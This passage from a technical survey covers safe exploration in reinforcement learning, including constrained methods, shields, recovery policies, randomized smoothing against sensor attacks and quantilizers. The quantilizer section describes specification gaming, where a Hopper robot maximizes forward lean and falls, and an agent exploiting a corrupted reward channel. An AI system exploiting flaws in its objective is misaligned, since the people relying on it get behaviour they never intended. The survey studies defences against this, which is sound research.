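For example, suppose a robot moves 1 cm left or right at each of 100 steps. If it tosses a coin at every step to choose the direction, it reverses about 50 times and typically ends up 10 cm from its starting point. If it keeps the result of each toss for ten steps, it reverses four or five times and typically ends up 32 cm away. The second method wears the motors less and covers more of the floor. But if there is a drop 25 cm to the robot's left, the robot reaches it in about 1% of runs with the first method and 34% with the second. An engineer who uses smooth noise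 therefore has to know what lies within the robot's longer range.

Raffin and colleagues make the noise depend on the robot's state. Their method draws a random rule that turns features of the state into a deviation, keeps the rule for a number of steps, and then draws a new one. While a rule is in use, similar states get similar deviations, so the motion stays smooth. Keeping each rule for longer makes the motion smoother, and the number of steps can be set to balance smoothness against performance. They trained three real robots this way: an elastic robot driven by tendons, a four-legged robot and a radio-controlled car.

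The best noise colour seems to depend on the algorithm. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarizes two earlier comparisons, in which pink noise did best with algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as SAC, and a colour halfway between white and pink did best with algorithms that learn only from the current policy's actions, such as PPO. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) tested 49 schedules that change the colour between white and red during training, on four tasks with a robot arm and a robot hand. The colour at the end of training had no effect on learning speed or final performance, but fading towards red halved the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in every task. Agents trained with constant red noise learned as efficiently as those trained with pink, with nearly half the jerk. López and Cruz recommend fading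 towards red as the default for algorithms that use stored experience. Their criteria were learning efficiency, final performance and smoothness, so a designer still has to check separately how often the slower noise makes an arm hit something.

### Learning from one's own slips

An agent can become more cautious by taking its own exploration noise into account. The standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto shows this with two algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The start and goal are in the bottom corners, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both agents take the move they rate highest nine times in ten and a random move otherwise.

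After a move $a$ from state $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, each algorithm shifts its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b),\qquad \text{SARSA: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

Here $a'$ is the move the agent actually makes next, even if that move is random. (SARSA stands for the state, action, reward, state and action used in the update.) Q-learning instead updates as if the next move will be the best one.

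On a square beside the cliff, the chance of a random step over the edge is $0.1\times\tfrac14=2.5\%$. Over all ten squares, the chance of falling is 22%, and a fall carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. Walking one row higher adds only two steps. SARSA learns a longer route away from the edge because its estimates include the falls. Q-learning leaves them out of its estimates and learns the shortest route, right along the edge, so it keeps falling during training.

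If the engineers switch off exploration after training, the Q-learning agent does better than the SARSA agent, since it walks along the edge without falling and reaches the goal sooner. SARSA keeps its distance from the edge because of the exploration noise, so if the noise fades gradually to zero during training, SARSA also learns to walk along the edge. An engineer who fades out exploration to make a robot safer can therefore end up with one that stays close to the edge, where wind or a worn motor could later make it slip and fall. An entropy bonus works differently, since it moved an agent away from a cliff even though a fence made falling impossible.

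SARSA also has to fall off the cliff to learn about it. On a physical machine, the designer wants to limit such failures during training, and the methods for doing so differ mainly in what they require in advance.

### A penalty that adapts to the cost

SAC-Lagrangian requires the least. The designer supplies a cost signal, such as 1 for every step spent in a dangerous area, and a budget $d$ for its expected total. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, explain how it extends SAC. One critic estimates future reward, $Q^r$, and another estimates future cost, $Q^c$. The actor favours actions with a high value of $Q^r-\beta Q^c$, plus the usual entropy bonus. In the simplest version, the weight $\beta$ then changes according to the measured cost $C$:

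$$\beta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \beta+\eta\,(C-d)\big).$$

The penalty rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under.

The delay in this loop is the method's main weakness. Suppose the budget is 5, an untrained policy costs 20 per run, and $\eta=0.02$. The weight then rises by 0.3 per update. If it must reach 6 to outweigh the reward, the controller exceeds its budget for 20 updates. After the cost comes down, the weight falls again, and the cost may rise as a result. The cost critic also needs examples of harm to learn from. SAC-Lagrangian is therefore designed to keep only the average cost within budget, and only at the end of training.

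Yang and colleagues move the harmful part of learning into a simulator, where they train a "guide" that receives the cost signal but no task reward. Its reward is the distance it covers at each step plus an entropy bonus. A guide trained with the entropy bonus alone was safe but explored only a small area.

A "student" then learns the real task. It controls the robot from the start of each run until the first unsafe step, when the guide takes over until the run ends. The student also earns a bonus for actions the guide would probably take. SAC-Lagrangian's weight $\beta$ sets the size of this bonus, so the student imitates the guide closely while its own policy is unsafe and less closely as it improves. Yang and colleagues prove that the guide stays within budget on the new task if the simulator preserves everything that affects the expected cost, the available actions are the same, and the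 new budget is at least as large.

They tested the method in Safety Gym, a simulator in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The easiest of the three tasks had one fixed hazard, and the hardest had eight hazards and a vase, all in new places for every run. They trained each method ten times. SAC-Lagrangian trained from scratch exceeded the budget early on the two easier tasks and never became safe on the hardest. Training it in advance on a task without the goal did not help, and sometimes made it worse. The guided student stayed within budget throughout. The only other method to do so had access to an expert that had already learned the target task.

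Both the guide and the student had to collect experience. When only the student did, it broke the budget early in training. When only the guide did, the robot was safe, but the student failed to learn a good safe policy. A variant that gradually shifted control from the guide to the student on a fixed schedule failed to stay safe on the two harder tasks.

The guarantee again concerns average cost. Because the guide intervenes only after an unsafe step, the method suits tasks that allow a few such steps, like brief entries into a restricted area. The guide intervenes too late if the first unsafe step is a collision with a person. The comparison leaves out the guide's own violations in the simulator.

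### Taking over before the violation

A recovery policy can act earlier if the controller predicts the risk of an action before carrying it out. *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for a robot arm that pushes a peg through a maze without a camera. The arm has to find its way by touching the walls and push movable obstacles aside, while keeping the contact force below a limit.

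The method needs examples of violations. In simulation, the arm made random moves from six areas of the maze, which produced 40,018 recorded steps, 185 of them with a violation. From these records, a risk critic learned to estimate

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A recovery policy learned to choose actions with a low estimate. During the main training, a SAC policy proposes each action. If its estimated risk is above 0.7, the recovery policy's action replaces it.

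With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.65$, this alarm discounts future violations very steeply. A violation certain to happen now scores 1, but one certain to happen a step later scores only 0.65, which is below the threshold. With accurate estimates, the recovery policy would take over only if the proposed action itself might exceed the force limit. This can work for an arm that can reduce its force immediately. A car that needs 20 steps to stop would score only about 0.0002 when it had to start braking, so it needs a discount factor much closer to 1.

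Zhang, Solak and colleagues ran each of four versions three times, for 1,500 episodes per run. Their full method also learned how stiff the arm should be at each step. It had the most successes and fewer violations than all but one version. That version had a recovery policy and a fixed low stiffness, and it got stuck because the arm was too soft to push the obstacles aside. The second-best version overall had adjustable stiffness and no recovery policy, so a compliant arm may have mattered as much as the risk prediction.

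The final policy succeeded in all 100 simulated tests without a violation, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. On the real arm, it succeeded in four of five trials. After retraining with smooth random errors in the simulated sensor readings, it succeeded in six of six, but there were too few trials to show an improvement. In a maze of a different shape, it failed to find the exit but never exceeded the force limit.

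This method aims to limit the chance of a violation per run but does not guarantee a particular limit. The threshold of 0.7 applies to a trained network's estimate, which discounts later violations, so it is not the probability of failure over the run. The recovery policy can also fail if noise affects its actions. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports a test on a simulated running robot with random noise added to every action, including the recovery actions. Over ten training runs, the average number of falls was 164 without noise, 182 with a noise level of 0.05 and 388 with 0.10. At 0.20, where the noise was about as large as the recovery actions, the average rose to 1,659. The number of falls varied widely between runs, but the last increase is too large for that variation alone to explain. Exploration noise should therefore stop when the recovery policy takes over.

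### Giving the policy a forecast of danger

A risk prediction can also serve as an extra input to the policy. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested this for driving. A separate network predicts the probability that the next collision or road departure will fall in each of 30 intervals covering the next 60 steps. The policy receives these probabilities along with its sensor data, and no separate mechanism blocks dangerous actions.

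They added the forecast to five algorithms that maximize reward under a cost limit. They trained the algorithms on 5,000 recorded traffic scenes from each of two collections, Waymo and nuPlan, replayed in a simulator where other vehicles react to the car. They then tested them on 1,000 new scenes per collection. The table shows the average cost per scene and the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination, first without the forecast and then with it. Each collision or road departure adds 2 to the cost.

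| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

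The forecast reduced the cost for four of the five algorithms on Waymo and three on nuPlan, but it more than doubled the cost for the other two on nuPlan. Only P3O improved on all four measures. Replaying the recorded human driving gave a cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan. The best policy's cost was about seven times as high on Waymo and sixteen times as high on nuPlan.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of the differences are statistically significant. Their test compares two versions of an algorithm on the same 1,000 scenes, so it indicates whether the difference would hold on similar scenes, but not whether it would recur if someone retrained the networks. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained each agent with only four random seeds.

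The forecast had a clearer benefit when the car's distance sensor was noisy. The cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10 at fairly low noise levels, while CPO with the forecast stayed below 3 at every level tested. With the forecast, steering and acceleration commands also varied less under noise. All five algorithms limit average cost, but they do not limit the cost of each run, even with the forecast.

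### Removing unsafe actions in advance

A shield checks every action before the machine carries it out, and removes or corrects the unsafe ones. The learner can then explore the remaining actions with any amount of randomness. If a policy gives braking a probability of 0.6, steering left 0.3 and steering right 0.1, and the shield rules out steering right, the remaining probabilities scale up to 0.67 and 0.33. For continuous commands, a shield can substitute a nearby safe command.

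Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) described an early version of this idea in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*. In their example, a robot crosses a grid while a janitor moves around it at random. The designer knows how both can move, but not how much energy the robot uses on each floor surface. Before the robot moves, a solver computes a set of permitted actions for every state. Any policy restricted to these actions keeps the probability of a collision within a limit $\lambda$. The robot then learns how much energy it uses on each surface by trying only permitted actions. If the best policy it finds still uses too much energy, the solver excludes that policy and computes another set.

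With $\lambda$ above zero, the solver cannot check each action separately. Junges and colleagues give an example with two choices in each of two states and a limit of 0.3. Three of the four combinations are safe, but the fourth reaches the bad state with probability 0.36. Either of its two actions is safe without the other, so the shield has to forbid one of them, even though some safe policies use it. Listing all such conflicts is impractical because their number can grow exponentially. In one family of examples, 40 states produce more than a million.

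The problem disappears when $\lambda=0$, because the shield then permits exactly the viable actions. Depending on $\lambda$, a shield can therefore either bound the probability of a violation per run or make it zero from the first step of training, which no other method here can do.

This guarantee depends on the model of the world. If the janitor can do something that the model rules out, or the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong, the shield may permit a fatal action. A shield can also cause the learner to rate dangerous actions as safe. This happens if the software records the action the learner proposed together with the harmless result of the corrected one. The learned policy is then dangerous without the shield.

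### Mixing with a policy known to be safe

Designers often lack a reliable model but have a cautious policy, such as driving slowly with a large gap to the car ahead. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, and Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use such a policy to offset the risk of exploration. At the start of each run, the controller picks the cautious policy with probability $\psi$ and otherwise picks the policy it is trying out. It follows its choice for the whole run.

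Let $d$ be the cost budget, $c_0$ the expected cost of the cautious policy, and $U$ an upper bound on the expected cost of the new one. The mixture stays within budget if $\psi c_0+(1-\psi)U\le d$, so whenever $U$ exceeds $d$, the smallest sufficient probability is

$$\psi=\frac{U-d}{U-c_0}.$$

Suppose the cost of a trip lies between 0 and 1, the budget is 0.2 and the cautious policy costs 0.05. In the first run, nothing is known about the new policy, so $U=1$ and the car follows the cautious policy with probability 84%. As data accumulate and $U$ falls, this probability drops to 73% at $U=0.6$ and 50% at $U=0.35$. Once $U$ reaches 0.2, the car can always use the new policy.

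The algorithms set the odds of the toss using a pessimistic upper bound on cost, but they choose which policy to try using an optimistic lower bound. They consider any policy whose lower bound is within budget, because a policy that looks bad after a few trials may turn out to be good.

Both papers prove that, with high probability, no run's expected cost exceeds the budget at any point in learning. Nor can a lower cost in one run offset an excess in another; as Stradi and colleagues remark, avoiding one collision doesn't repair an earlier crash. Li and colleagues call this zero constraint violation. Despite the name, it is the weakest of the three meanings of safety, since it limits only the average cost of each run, as calculated before the coin toss. In the example with $U=0.6$, the toss selects the new policy on 27% of trips, and on those trips the expected cost may be three times the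 budget.

The method learns slowly if the cautious policy is close to the limit. In Li and colleagues' bound, the performance loss from staying safe grows with $1/(d-c_0)^2$, so halving the margin $d-c_0$ quadruples it. Stradi and colleagues prove that no algorithm that keeps violations low can avoid some dependence on the margin. Both analyses cover finite sets of states and actions, but a robot that learns from camera images has far too many states to count visits to each.

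### Why zero violation can begin late

If the designer knows neither a safe policy nor a model, no algorithm can rule out violations in the first run. Suppose a machine has two levers, and one of them is harmful. Before the first pull, the machine has no data to distinguish a world in which the left lever is harmful from one in which the right lever is. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, even in such simple problems, an algorithm without prior knowledge cannot stay safe from the start and also learn to perform well. The guarantee of zero violation therefore begins at a point that depends on what the designer knows:

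- If the designer knows a safe policy and its expected cost, it begins with the first run.
- If the cost of the safe policy is unknown, the controller first repeats that policy to measure it. This phase is safe but yields little other information.
- If no safe policy is known, the controller has to find one, and it may exceed the budget while it searches.

The measuring phase can be long. Li and colleagues show that for one cost between 0 and 1, it takes at most about $8\ln(4T/\delta)/m^2$ runs, where $m$ is the safe policy's margin, $T$ is the total number of runs and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With a margin of 0.15, 100,000 total runs and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 5,650 runs of cautious driving before any exploration.

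When no safe policy is known, both papers pair two learning algorithms. One looks for policies that lower the cost under the constraint that currently matters most, and the other tracks which constraint that is. This phase ends when the accumulated savings are too large to be due to chance. The resulting "safe policy" is a random choice among all the policies tried in the phase. Its average cost is within budget, although some of the early policies it may select exceed the budget.

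After that, the guarantee holds for the remaining runs. The total violation is "constant" in the sense that it stops growing however long learning continues, but it can still be large. The number of runs that Li and colleagues show to be sufficient grows with $H^4S^2A/m^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps per run, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions and $m$ is now the largest margin any policy can achieve. For ten steps, 100 states and four actions, the numerator alone is 400 million. This is a worst-case bound and learning may be much faster in practice, but it shows why engineers prefer to get through this phase in a simulator.

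### Humanoid and aerial robots

In work from November 2026, Mestres and colleagues control how each training update changes the policy. Their method uses a batch of simulated runs to estimate the policy's performance, its safety cost and how both would respond to a small change in the network's parameters. Among the changes that should keep the cost within its limit, it makes the one closest to the change that would improve performance fastest. If the current policy is over the limit, the method allows only changes that reduce the excess.

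Safety is meant to be a bounded chance of violation per run. Training directly on that chance tended to stall, possibly because a yes or no for each run carries so little information. Mestres and colleagues therefore used a stricter limit of at most $\delta$ unsafe steps per run on average. For a ten-second run at 50 steps a second and $\delta=0.05$, the basic version allows an average of one unsafe step in 10,000. They also added a small penalty for coming close to the limit.

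They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, with five training runs per task. The robot had to keep its base at least 40 cm above the floor while squatting, and its head and base below 20 cm while crawling. In the walking task, far fewer runs had a violation with the method than with plain PPO. In the other two tasks, the method kept to the height limits and PPO did not. The method was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian on the squatting task, with very similar rewards. PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe states did about as well when the penalty was the right size, but that size differed between tasks and there was no clear way to choose it in advance.

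In another task, a small Crazyflie drone had to reach changing targets while some obstacles moved at random and others flew towards it. The violation rate stayed low throughout training. PPO with safety penalties earned more reward but violated the limits more often, and larger penalties made its training unstable. Training took place in simulation, so violations damaged no hardware. The trained policies then ran on the real humanoid and drone without further learning.

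The theory behind the method guarantees that, with high probability, the excess over the limit stays small throughout training if the starting policy is safe. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the theory's conditions, one of which is a minimum number of simulated runs per update. For a network with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates no larger than 1 per parameter, an error tolerance of 0.1 and 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, their formula requires nearly 500 million runs per update. PPO's usual shortcuts also introduce systematic errors of unknown size into the estimates, which add to the excess that the guarantee permits. The evidence that the robots stayed safe therefore comes from the measured violation rates, which were lower than the theory could guarantee.

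## Randomness as protection against adversaries and wrong objectives

An opponent who can predict a controller can prepare for it. If a security robot inspects the same gate at midnight every night, anyone who has watched it for a week can plan to enter through the other gate at that time. Choosing at random removes that advantage. It can also limit the damage from a badly written objective, because a controller that searches for the highest possible score tends to find actions that score well only because of the designer's mistakes.

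### A patrol with two sites

Suppose a robot can guard one of two sites each night. An intruder causes a loss of 3 at site A or 1 at site B, but only if the robot isn't there. The intruder knows the robot's program.

If the robot always guards A, the intruder goes to B and the loss is 1. If it always guards B, the loss is 3. Now let it guard A with probability $p$. An attack on A then costs $3(1-p)$ on average, and an attack on B costs $p$. The intruder picks whichever is larger, so the best patrol makes them equal:

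$$3(1-p)=p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac34.$$

Either attack now causes an average loss of 0.75. Raising $p$ makes B a better target and lowering it makes A a better target, so no patrol can guarantee a smaller average loss.

The guarantee holds even if the intruder knows $p$, provided that each night's draw stays secret. A fixed rota of three nights at A and one at B has the same proportions but no such guarantee, because an intruder who knows the rota can cause a loss of 1 on three nights and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5. A fair coin is more random than the best patrol, with an entropy of 1 bit compared with 0.81, but it leaves A unguarded half the time, so attacks there also cause an average loss of 1.5. Both schemes are worse than always guarding A, which limits the loss to 1.

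Mixing also has a price when nobody is adapting to the robot. Against a thief who picks a site by tossing a coin, always guarding A loses 0.5 on average and the mixed patrol still loses 0.75. (Eysenbach and Levine's theorem on adversarial rewards follows the same logic, with an opponent who changes the reward instead of choosing a site.)

### Noise against a tampered sensor

An attacker may instead alter what the controller observes. A tiny change in its input can make a trained network choose a different action, and an attacker with a copy of the network can compute that change. *Randomized smoothing* adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy receives it. The attacker can still shift the observation, but if the noise is much wider than the shift, the policy receives nearly the same distribution of inputs as it would without the attack.

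*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used this idea to bound a controller's total reward under attack. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, build on the same guarantee. Let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the attacker add $\delta_t$ to the observation at step $t$, within a budget for the whole run of

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2}\le\tau.$$

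If the smoothed policy earns a return of at least $C$ with probability $P(C)$ when nobody attacks, then under any such attack

$$P_{\text{attack}}(C)\ \ge\ \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(P(C)\big)-\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $x$.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a run fails only when the noise in one particular direction exceeds a threshold. If 99% of runs succeed without an attack, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. An attack of size $\sigma$ in that direction reduces the distance to 1.33 and the success rate to 91%. No other pattern of failures with the same initial success rate gives a larger drop, so 91% is guaranteed. The guaranteed success rate is 63% at $\tau=2\sigma$ and 25% at $3\sigma$.

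For a return that is never negative, the expected value is the area under the curve of $P(C)$, so applying the bound at every level gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}[\text{return}]\ \ge\ \int_0^\infty \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(P(C)\big)-\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\Big)\,dC.$$

A controller that earns 200 in 99% of runs and nothing in the rest averages 198. Under an attack of size $\sigma$, it still averages at least 182.

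If a run counts as successful when it has no collision, the formula can also bound the chance of a collision per run. An attack of size $\sigma$ can then raise a collision rate of 1 in 100 to at most about 1 in 11, and a rate of 1 in a million to at most about 1 in 11,000.

The attack budget is small because it covers the whole run. With $\tau=0.4$ and 200 steps, an attacker who shifts every observation equally can shift each by only $0.4/\sqrt{200}\approx0.028$. A sensor that reads 0.1 too high at every step amounts to an attack of size 1.41. Under an attack of that size, with $\sigma=0.4$, a controller that normally succeeds 99% of the time would have a guaranteed success rate of 11%.

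Wang and colleagues tried to raise these guarantees through training. The standard approach trains the policy with the same noise it will face later. Their method also widens the gap between the estimated values of the best action and the runner-up, so a changed observation is less likely to reverse the choice. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, they used 10,000 noisy runs for each certificate. When the policy received five consecutive observations at a time and the noise was 0.4, the method doubled the certified return for attack budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Training took about twice as long.

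The noise reduces ordinary performance. Wang and colleagues note that a smoothed agent's certified return is far below the same agent's return without noise, and drops quickly towards zero as the attack budget grows. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) studies agents that plan paths around each other. It certifies that an attack cannot change the chosen action, which is a different guarantee from a bound on return. The largest certified radius was 0.207, but noise of 0.10 cut the success rate to about 65% even without an attack. The agents therefore run without the noise, and the certificate does not apply to the policy they use.

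Other certificates address the weakness of an average. *CROP* (2021) included a bound on a chosen percentile of the return. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, replace the expected return by a quantity that, for small $|\beta|$, is close to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}]-\tfrac{|\beta|}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[\text{return}],$$

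so that variable results lower the score. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially against larger attacks, but too much made the policies overcautious and lowered the bounds again. Their derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation.

Li, Panda and Xiang describe a 2020 method, CARRL, that defends without randomness. It considers every possible true state within a given distance of the observation and picks the action with the best guaranteed value. CARRL has to compute bounds on the network's output layer by layer, whereas smoothing needs only test runs, which makes smoothing attractive for large models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing to models that process images and text. The extension works by sorting the models' answers into a fixed set of classes,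 such as commands for a service robot.

### Sampling from the best fraction

Even without an adversary, a controller can do harm if its objective leaves something out. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, trained the one-legged Hopper robot to maximize its average forward lean, when the real aim was to move forward without falling. The robot leaned forward and fell over. A maximizer searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, even if that behaviour scores highly only because of an error in the objective.

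Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The designer supplies a trusted base distribution $D$ over actions, such as the choices of careful human drivers. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the objective, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the base's probability, and draws from what remains:

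$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the cut falls within one action's probability, that action gets the remainder.

Suppose human couriers use 1,000 routes equally often, and the objective is to minimize travel time. The fastest route crosses a playground, which the objective doesn't take into account. The couriers take this route on one delivery in 1,000, while a maximizer takes it every time. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ chooses at random among the ten fastest routes, so it crosses the playground on one delivery in ten.

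The general bound takes one line. Let $h(a)\ge0$ be the harm from action $a$ that the objective leaves out. No action's probability exceeds $D(a)/q$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]=\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\le\sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_D[h].$$

With $q=0.01$ and a base risk of one in a million, the risk is at most one in 10,000. The risk reaches that limit if all the harmful actions are in the best 1%, as the playground route is. The designer does not need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

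The bound depends on random choice. A rule that always picks one action $a$ can multiply expected harm by up to $1/D(a)$. With continuous commands, each exact command has a base probability of zero, so a deterministic rule has no bound. Carey points out that this applies to rules that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour. The quantilizer scores highest on the objective among all rules that keep expected harm within $1/q$ times the base's, whatever the harm may be.

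The derivation assumes that the effects the objective omits can only be harmful. If they can also be benefits worth up to $c$, Carey's guarantee on total performance weakens by a further $(1-q)c/q$, or $99c$ at $q=0.01$. Large benefits may offset large harms in the base's average, and a quantilizer may keep the harms while discarding the benefits. If neither the harms nor the benefits are bounded, only copying the base exactly has a guarantee.

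Carey tested quantilizers on the one-legged robot, a car between two hills and a pinball game, with human demonstrations as the base. They achieved more of the real aim than the maximizers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation on the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The robot result gives little evidence about random choice, because the controller averaged the predicted movements at each joint instead of sampling. The gain came from imitating better demonstrations, and the $1/q$ bound does not cover an averaged action.

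*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) examines a softer form of random selection for language models, comparing picking the highest-scoring of $n$ responses with adding noise to the selection. If the scoring errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, then without noise the error in the chosen response's favour grows without limit as $n$ increases. With noise of scale $\sigma$, it levels off at $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$, so doubling the noise halves the limit.

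### Meeting a target instead of maximizing

A quantilizer still selects for higher scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the controller a target range instead. The designer chooses several measures, such as parcels delivered, energy used and collisions, and specifies which combinations of expected totals are acceptable. Any policy that achieves one of these combinations in expectation meets the target.

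In outline, the algorithm for one measure starts by calculating the lowest and highest expected totals still achievable after each action. It then freely picks a candidate action. If the target lies within the candidate's range, the controller can take that action. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses randomly between the candidate and an action whose range is on the other side of the target. Suppose the target is six parcels, the candidate's range is seven to ten, and another action's range is two to five. The algorithm aims for seven after the candidate and five after the other action, so a fair coin toss between them gives an expected total of six. The algorithm passes the new target on to the next state and repeats the process.

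Because the system can choose any adequate action, it can take safety into account when choosing. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing at random among adequate actions, because a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". They offer this as an analogy with quantilizers and do not prove or test it. They also suggest favouring actions that score well on separate safety criteria, but without maximizing those criteria, since they may contain errors too.

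One of these criteria conflicts with the case for an entropy bonus. For each state, it measures how unpredictable the future could become if the controller acted to maximize that unpredictability, and it favors states where this number is low. The number follows the same recursion as the soft value of a controller rewarded only for entropy, except that it also includes the world's own randomness. Massiani and colleagues want a controller to keep many options open so that it can recover from a disturbance, whereas Dima and colleagues want it to have fewer in case the controller itself malfunctions.

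The method guarantees that the expected totals meet the target, but only for a known model with finitely many states and no way to return to a state after leaving it. The designer can make the chance of a collision one of the measures and require it to stay below 0.1%. As with the Mars landing plans, the guarantee then covers only the average over the controller's random choices.

### Where the protection comes from

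The safety of choosing randomly among adequate actions depends on what share of them are harmful. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a case where that share is small. An agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold. Suppose ten of 1,000 states have falsely high readings, and at least 100 states pass the threshold. The agent then picks a false one at most 10% of the time. If only twelve states passed and ten were false, the figure would be 83%. The method also requires visiting every state before choosing, which a car cannot do safely.

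A quantilizer relies on a trusted base distribution to keep harmful actions rare. With $q=0.01$, a risk of one in 1,000 under the base allows a risk of up to one in ten under the quantilizer. Confirming a base risk of one in a million takes about three million runs without an incident. If the base is a learned imitation of human behaviour, it may give some probability to actions that no human would take. If it assigns a fatal manoeuvre a probability of one in 10,000, the quantilizer may choose that manoeuvre as often as once in 100 decisions, even though the human drivers it imitates never did.

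*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes this problem for a related method, which penalizes a policy for departing from an imitation of a trusted person. The optimizer can exploit unusual actions that the imitation is too uncertain to rule out. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitation that assigns little probability to anything the trusted person might never do and requests help when uncertain, though in an extreme case it may rule out every action.

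### Repeated choices and narrow recoveries

The $1/q$ bound applies to one draw. If a controller quantilizes separately at every decision, each decision can carry the full risk of one in 10,000, and these risks add up over a run, as they do with exploration noise. Risks add up in the same way for a policy that meets its target by drawing a new adequate action at each step.

Quantilizing can multiply the risk more for accidents that require several mistakes in a row. Suppose a crash requires two consecutive errors, each with a base probability of one in 1,000, so that the crash has a base probability of one in a million. Quantilizing each decision can raise the probability of each error 100-fold, to one in ten, and the probability of the crash 10,000-fold, to one in 100. Over $T$ decisions, the factor can grow to $(1/q)^T$. MIRI's summary likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers behave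 poorly in repeated games.

Quantilizing once over complete plans keeps the factor at $1/q$ for the whole run, but it leaves little room to improve on the base distribution. If a factor of 100 is spread evenly over a 100-step plan, the increase in each action's probability relative to the base is less than 5%.

The bound applies to every action, so it also limits rare good ones. Suppose one human driver in 1,000 makes the right correction in a particular skid. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ makes it at most one time in ten, while a maximizer with a correct objective makes it every time. Lowering $q$ to 0.001 could allow the right correction every time, but it would also let the expected harm reach 1,000 times that of the base. By contrast, a target policy that requires a 99% chance of regaining control must put nearly all its probability on the few actions that achieve it, which leaves hardly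 any randomness to protect against a mistake in the measures.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, seek protection from wrong objectives without sampling from a best fraction. Their theoretical agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a very large negative reward as possible. After a long run of good results, it avoids untried schemes that might lead to such a reward. When its predicted value falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes control. They prove that the agent's own policy will not trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. This method, too, depends on something trusted, and in a skid the mentor would have to respond before the car left the road.

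## Whether action entropy predicts failure

A mentor or backup controller can take over in time only if a warning comes before the failure. Action entropy is an attractive warning signal because a stochastic controller already computes the action probabilities, so calculating their entropy takes almost no extra computation. The hypothesis is that when a controller spreads its probability over many actions, it has not found a good one and is therefore likely to fail.

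Researchers usually judge a warning signal by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two failed runs have entropies of 0.9 and 0.4 bits, and two successful runs have 0.6 and 0.2. The failed run has the higher entropy in three of the four pairs of one failed and one successful run, so the AUROC is 0.75.

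### When high entropy is harmless and low entropy is not

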